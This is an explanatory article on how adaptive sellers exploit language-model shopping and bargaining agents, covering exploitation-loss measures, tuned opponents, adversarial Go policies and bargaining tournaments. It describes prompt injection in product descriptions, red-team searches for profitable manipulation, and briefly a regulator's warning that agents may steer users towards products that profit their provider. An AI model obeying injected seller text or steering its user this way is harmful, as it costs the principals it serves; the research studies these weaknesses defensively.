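# Exploitation of language-model agents by adaptive counterparties in simulated marketplaces

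## Software agents that trade for people, and what it means to exploit one

A language model is a program that generates text. A language-model agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools, which acts over many steps without a person approving each one. Some agents now trade on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. They look for goods, haggle over prices and sometimes pay. The counterparty is whoever is on the other side of the deal, whether a seller, buyer, supplier or rival. To exploit an agent is to profit from a predictable weakness in it. Researchers study this mostly in simulated marketplaces, where the goods and money are imaginary and the same market can run hundreds of times.

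In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer and competition regulator, distinguishes agents from chatbots by what they do between the request and the result. An agent may break a goal into subtasks, fetch live data from other services, make payments and store a memory of past dealings. The regulator's worked example is a service that monitors a household's bills, negotiates offers and switches providers, alerting the user before any irreversible step. Agents are economically attractive because, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity*, they can ask many sellers for quotes at once and keep looking for a better one at far lower cost than a human broker.

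### How an agent keeps track of a negotiation

The model normally stays the same throughout a negotiation. It produces each message from its context window, the text it can take in at once. For a buyer's agent, that text includes the principal's instructions, the seller's messages, the agent's earlier replies and any search results. Ordinary software around the model assembles this text. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search or an offer, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text.

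Context windows are finite, and a new conversation usually starts with a fresh one, so developers let agents keep notes in a file or database that the software can load later. An agent that lost money to a seller last week can take the loss into account this week only if some record of it is loaded into the window. However, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a player in a game between agents can sometimes gain by not recording what it has seen, and that imperfect memory can either help or hurt efficiency.

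The model also reads the seller's words in the same context window as the principal's instructions, and has to work out which text to obey. This makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, text placed where an agent will read it and written to be mistaken for an instruction. For example, a seller might add a line to a product description telling any visiting agent to stop comparing and buy.

### One purchase, from search to payment

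In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a classified-ads market in which Claude agents did all the trading for 69 of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what price. The answers became standing instructions for that employee's agent. The agents then posted offers and bargained in a chat channel without asking a human for approval.

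One employee wanted a bicycle. The buyer's agent posted a request for any bike and said it could spend up to $100. A seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair and suggested about $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the repairs and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted at once.

Anthropic settled its employees' accounts afterwards with gift cards. Buying from a shop also requires payment, and since November 2026 some agents can take part in that step too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment service for the company's agents, initially for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches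 ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) explains that the card network then supplies a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

A person therefore still approves the purchase, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time period, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Even now, this approval protects users better against unauthorized charges than against bad deals. A user can refuse a total of $65, but cannot tell from the total alone whether the agent overlooked a better offer or gave way too early.

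The sums at stake are small so far. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a Bain & Co. analysis that puts AI assistants at under 1% of retailers' web traffic, and reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. But Cheq, which sells verification of shopping agents and so has an interest in the matter, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). Some retailers have banned agents from their sites (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). In October 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, set out how existing law applies to personal agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). In November it wrote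 to ministers with its expectations of the firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

### Markets with agents on both sides

The bicycle was sold in a two-sided agent market, where agents represent both buyers and sellers. Most shopping agents do not yet work in such markets. They click and type on websites built for people, where the shop provides a page with a price instead of an agent.

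Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, expect this arrangement to give way to one in which every consumer has an assistant agent, every business has a service agent, and the two deal directly. They reason that agents would make communication easier. People who might save money with a new tax preparer often stay with the old one because switching means explaining their whole financial situation again. An assistant agent could explain it to fifty preparers with almost no effort from the customer. Rothschild and colleagues argue that if enough people used such agents, platforms that now earn fees by matching buyers with sellers could lose much of their power.

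Rothschild and colleagues distinguish unscripted interaction, in which agents can discuss anything in ordinary language instead of filling in a form, from unrestricted interaction, in which an agent may deal with any other agent. Technology makes unscripted interaction possible, but whether interaction is unrestricted depends on who controls the market. A large firm could give assistants away and let them talk only to businesses on its own platform, creating an "agentic walled garden". The alternative is an open "web of agents" that anyone can join. Rothschild and colleagues expect more innovation and competition in the open version. Microsoft's *Opening digital markets so AI can shop — and negotiate — for you*, which presents their work to a general audience, also points to Magentic Marketplace, a simulated environment that Microsoft researchers built to study such markets.

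Agents can be exploited in both a walled garden and an open web. The owner of a walled garden can filter out fraudulent sellers, but can also use its position to extract profit from everyone inside. An open web admits any seller, including one that has spent months studying how a popular assistant responds. In either case, a buyer's agent that deals with service agents instead of web pages no longer sees just a posted price, but faces a counterparty that can respond to what it says.

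### Surplus, and who gets it

Suppose the buyer of the folding bike would have paid at most $80, and the seller would have taken no less than $30. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Each side's surplus is what it gains from the deal. At a price of $65, the buyer's surplus is 80 − 65 = $15 and the seller's is 65 − 30 = $35, for a total of $50. Any price between $30 and $80 leaves both sides better off and produces the same total, so haggling only settles how they divide it.

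Deception can change the total surplus. Suppose the seller hides a cracked frame, and the bike is really worth only $20 to the buyer. At $65, the buyer loses $45 while the seller still gains $35, so together they are $10 worse off than if they had not traded. Simulations often measure consumer welfare, the sum of all buyers' surpluses in a market. This sum can be fairly high even when a few buyers did very badly.

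### Exploitation, hard bargaining and plain mistakes

A seller who refuses to go below $78 for the bike takes nearly all of the surplus. That is hard bargaining, and it carries a risk, because the buyer may walk away and leave the seller with an old bike. Now suppose the buyer's agent has a fixed habit: it always counters at $55 and then accepts the midpoint between the two offers. A seller who asks $75 gets $65. A seller who knows the habit asks $105 and gets $80, the buyer's entire surplus, with no risk of losing the sale. This is exploitation in the sense used here: the counterparty gains from a predictable weakness in the agent, and the gain would disappear if the agent behaved differently. (One accepted midpoint in Anthropic's market does not, of course, establish that the agent had any such habit.)

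Real cases are harder to classify. Anthropic ran its market in four parallel versions. A bike that sold for $65 in one version went to the same buyer for $38 in another, where a smaller Claude model represented the seller. The buyer benefited from the seller's weaker representation, but nothing in that run indicates that the buyer's agent had identified a weakness and targeted it. Ordinary bargaining between unequal negotiators would look the same. To establish exploitation, a researcher has to show that the weakness recurs and that a counterparty can profit by targeting it.

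Agents can also lose money when no one is exploiting them. One agent bought an Anthropic employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In a larger trial, which Wahba describes, Visa gave 22 personal agents 15 shopping tasks each, covering a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the tasks led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask relevant questions, such as whether a television had to work with games. Shahidi and colleagues say such failures happen because people cannot state all their preferences and agents misinterpret some of the ones people do state.

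The difference between an agent's own mistakes and exploitation matters for markets as well as for individual shoppers. Hadfield and Koh observe that when a market is large and agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, prices can still reflect what people want. This no longer holds once agents err in the same direction or a third party manipulates their choices. Sellers can also exploit an agent's own mistakes if they are predictable. For example, if an agent reliably forgets to ask whether a television is suitable for games, a seller can take advantage of the omission to sell it an unsuitable one.

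An agent may also be disloyal to its own user. The Competition and Markets Authority warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer its user towards products that earn its provider more. This can happen even when every seller is honest.

### Four grades of counterparty

Shahidi and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents become more important in markets. They compare this exploitation to the way some website owners manipulate search rankings. How much of it a test can detect depends on what the counterparty can do, and tests use four grades of counterparty.

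1. A fixed script makes the same offers in the same order, whatever the agent does. A shop with a posted price is the simplest case.
2. Fixed deceptive text adds dishonesty without adding any reaction. The researcher writes false claims, invented reviews or a prompt injection before the run starts and leaves them unchanged.
3. A reacting language model reads the agent's messages and adjusts its offers or arguments within the run. It usually starts the next run with no knowledge of the last, and it may not be looking for weaknesses at all.
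4. A tuned opponent learns across many runs against one particular agent. Its designer, or an automatic search, tries different prices and messages, keeps whatever earned the most and tries again.

Scripts and fixed texts are fixed counterparties because their behaviour does not respond to the agent. Reacting models and tuned opponents are adaptive, to very different degrees. For example, the buyer's agent that always accepts the midpoint pays $65 against a script that asks $75, and appears to bargain well. A reacting model might find a higher opening price by chance. A tuned opponent would find within a few dozen attempts that it could ask $105, and would then ask that of every customer who used the agent. The agent's exploitation loss is the resulting fall in its earnings compared with what it earned in its test.

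Much of the evidence on trading agents comes from testing them against scripts, fixed texts and models that react to them. These tests can show that a weakness exists, but they are less useful for estimating how much an agent would lose to a seller with the time and motive to study that weakness. Anthropic's market used reacting models, and the company says it did not make the setting especially adversarial. At the end of 2025, Hadfield and Koh found few benchmarks of any kind for agents that deal with other agents.

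### Three alleged weaknesses

Researchers and critics make three main claims about how these agents fail, and each needs a different kind of test.

The simplest weakness is that agents take the first acceptable offer. They show first-proposal bias if they choose the offer that arrives first more often than its merits justify. Accepting quickly can be sensible when the offer is good and waiting is costly. A fair test is to shuffle the arrival order of identical offers and check whether the agents' choices follow it. If they do, sellers have a reason to compete on speed instead of on price or quality.

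Critics also say that agents believe manipulative sellers. The test is to offer agents the same goods at the same price, with and without the misleading text. The results need careful interpretation because "manipulation" covers everything from flattering adjectives to prompt injection, and an agent may resist one and fall for another. Some false claims would also fool a careful person, and believing a claim it had no way to check does not make an agent gullible.

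The remaining claim is that agents do not learn from losses and will trade again with a partner who has cheated them. A test of this claim has to establish whether the agent's context window contained a record of the earlier fraud. If it did not, the fault lies in the software that manages the agent's notes, and a better model would not fix it. If it did and the agent bought again anyway, the fault lies in the agent's decision. It is uncertain how often the problem would arise in practice. Rothschild and colleagues predict more one-off transactions and fewer lasting relationships between customers and businesses, which would give an agent fewer chances to learn from its own experience and make it more dependent on ratings from other people's agents.

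## What theory says a test against fixed opponents can miss

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, can show how misleading an agent's test score can be when the sellers in the test do not adapt to the agent.

### The exploitation-loss formula

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Let π be the agent's policy, σ the counterparty's policy, and u(π, σ) the agent's average payoff under those policies. A test runs π against a fixed set of counterparties, and the agent's score is the average of u over that set.

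The counterparty also has a payoff. A self-interested counterparty that knows π picks the policy that earns it the most. Call this policy σ*, the best response to π. Then:

exploitation loss = average of u(π, σ) over the test's counterparties − u(π, σ*)

The counterparty is trying to make money, and the agent's loss is only a by-product. The loss can be negative if, for example, a seller learns that an agent always returns after fair treatment and offers it better terms than the test sellers did. The exploitation loss also depends on the test, so a developer can reduce it by making the test sellers harsher, which lowers the agent's test score without making the agent any less exploitable.

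Exploitation loss resembles an older measure, exploitability, used for two-player zero-sum games such as chess and two-player poker. One side's gain in these games is the other's loss, so an opponent who maximises its own payoff also minimises the agent's. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) define the measure as the payoff a perfect player can guarantee, called the value of the game, minus the agent's payoff against its worst-case opponent, averaged over the two players. It is never negative, and perfect play scores zero. Exploitation loss uses the agent's own test score as the baseline instead of perfect play.

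Trade is not zero-sum, so hurting the agent and profiting from it can require different policies. Suppose an agent will pay up to $80 for an item worth $100 to its principal. A spiteful seller would refuse to sell, leaving no surplus, while a self-interested seller would ask $80, leaving a surplus of $20. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) makes the same distinction. It reports exploitability for zero-sum games, and for other games it reports the tested player's payoff against an opponent that maximizes its own payoff. When several responses are equally profitable for the opponent, it assumes the one that is best for the tested player.

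### A buyer who takes the first offer

Suppose a buyer's agent values an item at $100 and accepts the first offer it receives if the price is $100 or less. In the test, fixed sellers ask $60, $70 or $80 with equal probability. The agent's surplus is $40, $30 or $20, an average of $30.

The test can show that accepting the first offer costs the agent money. If the agent collected three independent offers and took the cheapest, it would pay $60 in 19 cases out of 27, $70 in seven and $80 in one. Its average surplus would be (19 × 40 + 7 × 30 + 1 × 20) / 27 = $36.67, so accepting the first offer seems to cost $6.67 per purchase.

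Now suppose the agent buys repeatedly from an adaptive seller, who starts at $70 and raises the price by $5 after each sale, up to $100. The agent accepts every offer. Its surplus is $30 in the first round, then $25, $20, $15, $10 and $5, and nothing from the seventh round on.

| Rounds | Surplus the test predicts | Surplus against the adaptive seller | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $30 | $0 |
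| 3 | $90 | $75 | $15 |
| 7 | $210 | $105 | $105 |
| 20 | $600 | $105 | $495 |

After three rounds the agent has earned 83% of what the test predicted, a shortfall that could be mistaken for bad luck. After 20 rounds it has earned 17.5%, or $105, and it earns that much only because the seller needs time to learn the agent's policy. A seller who knew the policy from the start would play the best response, which is to ask $100 immediately, and the exploitation loss would be the full $30 per round.

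A more cautious agent might also take the first offer but refuse any price above $80. It earns the same $30 on average in the test, and no number of extra test runs would distinguish the two agents. Against the adaptive seller, it buys at $70, $75 and $80, then refuses $85. If the seller then returns to $80 for the remaining rounds, the cautious agent earns $395 over 20 rounds, nearly four times as much as the less cautious agent.

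### Why the score hides the weakness

The test sellers gain nothing from the agent's willingness to pay $100, because the researcher set their prices beforehand. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks but can be exploited themselves.

Having a language model play the seller may not solve this problem. Current language models often fail to insist on an agent's exact limit once the agent reveals it, so the bargaining benchmark *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses a programmed counterparty that does. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that when models negotiated with each other, the better-informed side did not capture most of the surplus, although standard theory predicts that it should.

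A stronger opponent is not necessarily a better test. Timbers and colleagues trained a program to play Leduc poker, a very small version of the game, and matched it against a stronger, nearly unexploitable program. The stronger program won only 30% of what a best response could have won, because it played safely instead of targeting its opponent's mistakes. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random cannot lose on average, but only breaks even against someone who always picks rock.

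Measuring exploitation loss requires a search for the best response, which means building a tuned opponent. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) did this with a program that repeatedly revised a language-model opponent's instructions to raise its profit. In one of their games, two players divide 100 units and each has costs of 30, so an agreement produces a total surplus of 40. Before the search, the opponent earned 20 to 22 units on average against each of six models. Afterwards it earned between 39 (against GPT-5.2, with wide uncertainty) and 65 (against GPT-OSS-120B). Its average was above 40 against five of the models, so those five must have accepted deals that lost them money, although they could have walked away at no cost.

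A test can also end before the counterparty has learned enough to do much damage, as in the three-round version of the pricing example. A short test would be even more misleading against the seller in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). The buyer in that paper uses a common type of learning algorithm that favours whichever bid has earned the most so far. With the paper's amounts converted to dollars, the item is worth $25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter. The best fixed price would earn the seller an average of $25 per round.

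The seller gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges $100 in the second half. The buyer keeps a separate running total of gains and losses for each value of the item. When the item is worth $25, buying gains $25 in each free round and loses $75 in each expensive one, so the buyer keeps overpaying until two-thirds of the way through the game. When the item is worth $50, the early gains cover the later losses until the end of the game. Over 300 rounds the seller takes in about $10,000, compared with $7,500 from the best fixed price. In a test that stopped after 150 rounds, the buyer would have got everything free.

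With a more elaborate set of bids, the seller can extract almost the item's full value, an average of $50 per round. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to several buyers at once. The seller in the example has an advantage because it knows how the buyer learns, even though it does not react to anything during the game. Even a script can therefore be dangerous if its author wrote it to exploit a particular agent.

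These theorems apply to specific algorithms, which language-model agents do not normally run. However, an agent that chose suppliers by their average performance in its notes might be similarly vulnerable. Braverman and colleagues also found a defence, an improved buyer that checks whether it would have done better by behaving as it does when the item is worth less to it. The seller can do essentially no better against this buyer than charge the best fixed price.

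Averaging can also hide the worst case. Suppose one test seller in ten asks $100 and the rest ask $60, $70 or $80 as before. The first-offer agent's average surplus falls from $30 to $27, which might not worry its developer. In a real market, the other sellers could notice that the $100 seller makes the most money and copy its price. The average would then fall towards zero even though the agent had not changed. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that head-to-head results depend strongly on the pool of opponents.

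Researchers often rank models by having them play each other, but this ranking cannot reveal a weakness that all the models share. If every buyer's agent in a tournament takes the first offer, the habit does not affect which agent ranks highest. Such weaknesses are plausible in shopping agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which cites the first-proposal bias found in the Magentic Marketplace simulation, argues that when many consumers delegate to the same AI systems, the systems' biases give sellers a single predictable target.

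### Superhuman Go programs and their weak opponents

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was strong on average but had a large weakness. In 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's neural network to predict its moves.

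The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet it lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large circular group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

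KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this flaw before. Other top Go programs shared it, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which KataGo had already beaten in matches that did not expose the flaw. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help.

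KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The adversary won steadily fewer games and eventually lost all 50 against one updated version. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against that version playing at a superhuman setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries:

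- After more training on positions from known attacks, KataGo lost 91% of games to an adversary that used a different trick.
- After nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, it lost 81% of games to an adversary trained with less than 5% of its computing power.
- A Go program built on a different type of neural network lost 78% of games to a variant of the original attack.

The defences did make attacks harder. When the program in the second test examined eight times as many positions per move, its adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4%, although a different adversary still won 42% of games when the program examined far more positions than that. Tseng and colleagues concluded that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack, but not against an opponent that can train again. Their conclusion is a reason for caution about the defence in *Profit is the Red Team*, which turned the agents'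 losing games into short rules for their prompts. The rules stopped most of the attacks already found, but a seller could search for new ones.

The Go results show that great skill does not guarantee robustness. They cannot be used to estimate how much money a shopping agent would lose, because Go is a zero-sum game and the adversaries could practise against their target as often as they liked.

### Pricing agents facing buying agents

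Economic theory can also describe when a seller would choose to exploit an agent. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) models a seller's pricing agent that makes offers to a buyer's agent that has a price cap. Each agent estimates the item's value from its own data, and the buyer's agent accepts only prices that leave the buyer a set share of its estimate. The work is mathematical and includes no experiments.

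Two agents with the same idea of fairness may still fail to trade. Suppose both principals want the buyer to keep 20% of the item's value. The pricing agent estimates the value at $100 and asks $80. The buying agent estimates it at $90, so it will pay at most $72 and refuses. A researcher who saw only the refusal might mistake a disagreement about value for tough bargaining.

A cap limits how much the buyer can lose, but the seller can also set its price to match the cap. Suppose the buying agent will pay up to $60 if it has unfavourable information about the item and up to $90 if it has favourable information, and the seller does not know which cap applies. An offer of $60 always succeeds. An offer of $90 succeeds only with the higher cap, but it earns more on average if the chance of that cap is above two-thirds. If the chance is 75%, asking $90 brings in $67.50 on average, so a seller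 that will never meet the buyer again asks $90.

Repeat business can change this decision. In Xie's model, an offer above the cap damages the relationship and makes future sales less profitable, even if the buying agent refuses it, because it reveals that the seller was willing to overcharge. The seller keeps to $60 if the expected future damage exceeds the extra $7.50 today. This is more likely when the seller cares about future profits and the buyer can reliably trace the offer back to the seller. A seller who can start again under a new name has no such reason for restraint. The adaptive seller in the earlier example has none either, because the first-offer agent never penalizes it for raising its price.

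Buyers can also act strategically. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) studies a seller who tries to learn what a buyer will pay, and a buyer who knows this. A patient buyer can turn down a profitable purchase today to keep later prices low. The seller can reliably learn the right price only if the buyer values future gains sufficiently less than present ones. An agent that refused $75 in the pricing example might therefore do better in the long run than one that accepted, although it would score worse in a one-round test.

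### How much a real counterparty could extract

Real sellers may lack the repeated access they need to adapt. A shop that sells someone a television every five years cannot raise that person's price by $5 after each sale. But if thousands of customers use the same assistant, the 20 rounds in the example could be sales to 20 different people. A seller might also be able to subscribe to the assistant and practise against it privately. Limited access protects customers better where sellers cannot tell who uses which agent, because sellers must then offer everyone the same terms, and a price aimed at one agent's weakness may drive other customers away.

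Competition can also limit what a seller extracts if the agent compares offers. If a rival always sells the item for $70, an agent that checks both prices will never pay the adaptive seller $75. The first-offer agent does not compare prices, so it could still pay $75 if the adaptive seller always replies first.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) measured the effect of adaptation in a simulated car-rental market with six competing sellers. Language models played the renters, their assistants and the sellers. Half of the renters received an assistant, which could cancel an unwanted add-on for them. Assistants that could cancel on their own saved their users $13.70 per renter per day when the sellers' terms were frozen, but $8.70 once the sellers could change them. The frozen test therefore overstated the benefit by more than half.

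The sellers raised the daily rental rate by $4.40, which recovered some of their lost fees but far from all of them. About $3.70 of the remaining saving came from assistants ensuring that their users got a car at all, which the price changes hardly affected. This is good evidence that competing sellers may take back only part of an agent's benefit. It is weaker evidence about targeted exploitation, because the sellers could not see who had an assistant and adjusted to the market as a whole.

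Worst-case measures can also be too pessimistic. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the program. The Go researchers did this by reporting each adversary's computing power as a share of its target's.

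A good policy can also make exploitation unprofitable. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on repeated games in which each side is tempted to be greedy but both do better by cooperating. Models trained only to maximise their own rewards learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which was too cooperative. A model trained with a method that takes the other player's incentives into account cooperated but punished greed, and a new opponent trained against it learned to cooperate instead of exploiting it.

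A fairer measure of a trading agent than the worst case alone would be its loss after a given number of attempts by the counterparty. In the pricing example, the total shortfall is zero after one sale, $15 after three and $495 after 20. Such figures are minimum estimates, because a better search might find a more profitable strategy. Timbers and colleagues searched for ways to beat a chess program and succeeded against an early version but not against later ones. They suspected their search had failed because it never won a game it could learn from.

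## Short bargaining games between two agents

The easiest way to test a trading agent is to have it haggle with another agent over a single sale. The researcher gives each side a private reservation price, limits the number of turns and scores each side on the surplus it takes. The counterparty is usually a language model that reacts to the agent's moves, and both sides start each game with a fresh context window.

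The newest large study of this kind comes from Yale University. On December 5, 2026, the university highlighted an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The notice did not include the names of the paper or the models, but its figures match those of a tournament that Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues describe in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026).

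### One game, turn by turn

The Yale games use a catalogue of 2,332 Craigslist and Amazon listings. The seller posts an asking price, then the buyer and seller take turns for at most ten rounds. Each agent can look up the item's past high and low prices, send messages, make a formal offer, accept or reject one, or walk away, which leaves both sides with nothing. Only formal offers and acceptances count, so software can score every game without guessing whether an agent meant a price it mentioned in a message. The instructions state the agent's price limit, tell it to check every deal against that limit, and include bargaining advice, such as opening aggressively and pacing concessions.

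Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the rules with a used laptop that has sold for between $800 and $1,500. The seller will take no less than $900 and the buyer will pay no more than $1,200, so they have $300 of surplus to divide. The seller asks $1,400. The buyer objects that this is too much and offers $950. The seller says it cannot go that low and lowers the price to $1,150. The buyer offers $1,050, the seller accepts, and each side gains $150.

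The study measures how readily each side concedes by its concession rate, the share of the gap between its offer and its limit that it gives up in a round. The seller started $500 above its limit and came down by $250, a rate of 50%. The buyer started $250 below its limit and went up by $100, a rate of 40%.

The even split does not reveal how much more the buyer would have paid if the seller had kept pressing.

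In a third of the tournament's games, no price suits both sides. For example, a laptop buyer's upper limit might be $850 and the seller's lower limit $1,100. The right outcome is then no sale, because in any agreement at least one agent would break its principal's limit.

### Who won the Yale tournament, and why

Each of the five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 items. That makes 25 pairings and 15,000 games. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus in games where a deal was possible and the two sides reached a valid one.

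| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (Google) | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (Google) | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 took the most surplus and had the highest deal rate in both roles, closing 98.0% of possible deals as buyer and 95.6% as seller.

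As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, at a rate of 55%. With a $900 limit on the laptop, o3 would typically have opened at about $2,740. One concession at its usual rate would have brought its price to about $1,730, close to where DeepSeek-V3 would have opened. The high opening price let o3 make large concessions while staying far above its limit.

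As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model, at 47%. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest, at 67%, and its games were the shortest. Against o3 it kept only 11.6% of the surplus, which would be about $35 on the laptop. Despite conceding quickly, it closed only 86.4% of possible deals, the lowest rate of any buyer. It did worst on cheap items, where there was little room between the two limits. Bergemann and colleagues cite a similar pattern in human bargaining, from a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

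The tournament does not prove that fast concessions caused the poor results, because it compares only five models, which differ in many other ways. o3 did best as a seller while conceding fastest. An agent's opening offer seems to matter as much as how quickly it concedes. Instructing the same model to concede at different rates and comparing its earnings would be a stronger test.

The tournament also does not establish that o3 exploited anyone. It took 67.7% of the surplus when selling to a copy of itself and 88.4% when selling to Gemini-2.5-Flash, but it may have been bargaining hard with everyone and met less resistance from Flash. Still, a seller who knew that a customer used Flash could copy o3's approach. Flash's exploitation loss as a buyer is therefore probably at least 13 percentage points, the gap between its average share and its share against o3.

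### A weakness that only one opponent exposed

Games where no deal should have happened give clearer evidence of a hidden weakness. Buyers hardly ever broke their limits in these games. Sellers did so slightly more often, GPT-4.1 in 2.3% of the games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 1.9%, though both rates look low enough to ignore.

But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 23 of 200 games (11.5%). Those 23 sales account for its entire 2.3% average over 1,000 games, so it never sold below its limit in the 800 games against the other four buyers. Flash's 19 below-limit sales also all went to o3.

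No one had tuned o3 to find this weakness, so a varied panel of opponents can expose a flaw by chance if one of them applies the right kind of pressure. The result also gives a seller's principal a reason to look at the seller's worst pairing as well as its average result.

### Newer models and human negotiators

All five models in the Yale tournament date from 2025. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, in simulated supply-chain negotiations. All 1,440 ended in agreement, but each model's share of the surplus depended heavily on the opposing model. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 took 37.9% of the surplus against a copy of itself and 66.4% against Qwen3-Max. Gemini-3-Pro took 79.0% against Qwen3-Max. The paper concludes that a bargaining advantage is a property of a pairing of models, not of a single model. A developer who tests an agent only against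 copies of itself could therefore misjudge how it will do against other models.

An agent that loses to another model may still bargain at least as well as its principal would. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), another Yale study, found that a representative leading agent matched or beat trained business students. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), however, compared four models with human negotiators and found that the models' strategies varied little and that better models were no better at bargaining. The two studies tested different models, and *PieArena* ranks agents by what they earn, while *LLM Rationalis?* introduces measures of when negotiators concede and how rigid they are.

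Language models may also be poor at exploiting what they know about each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over several attributes of a deal at once and told some of them what the other side wanted. The informed agents accurately represented those preferences early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They often conceded something the other side valued without asking for something they valued in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual turns look more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

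This fits the finding in *Used Car Salesbots?* that better-informed models failed to capture most of the surplus. It also weakens the case for using an ordinary model to represent a determined seller, because such a model could recognise that a buyer is desperate for quick delivery and still not charge for it.

### Overpaying and broken budgets

Early benchmarks showed more basic failures. Bergemann and colleagues review studies from 2024 in which models often accepted offers worse than an available alternative, lost track of their goals between rounds and made irrational concessions under pressure. They also describe NegotiationArena, a platform with several kinds of bargaining game, where models used a limited range of strategies. Some early pressure tactics were crude. In one game, an agent dividing $100 offered its counterparty $50. After the counterparty mocked its negotiating skills,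 the agent ended up giving away $60.

Similar problems appear when agents shop for consumers. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study in which a buyer's agent had a budget and a seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than they would have in an equal match, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. In one game, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

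A 2% difference in price can't be compared directly with the gaps in the Yale tournament, because the two studies use different measures. The laptop buyer paid $1,050 and gained a surplus of $150. Paying 2% more would have cost the buyer another $21, or 14% of that surplus. On goods with thin margins, a small overpayment can take most of the buyer's potential gain.

The Yale buyers broke their limits much less often than the iPhone example might suggest. Different models may explain part of this, but the instructions probably helped too, because they told each agent to recall its limit and calculate its gain before deciding. Developers can also enforce limits in software instead of relying on the model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which software enforces the same rules on legal offers for nine language models and for rule-based and trained negotiators.

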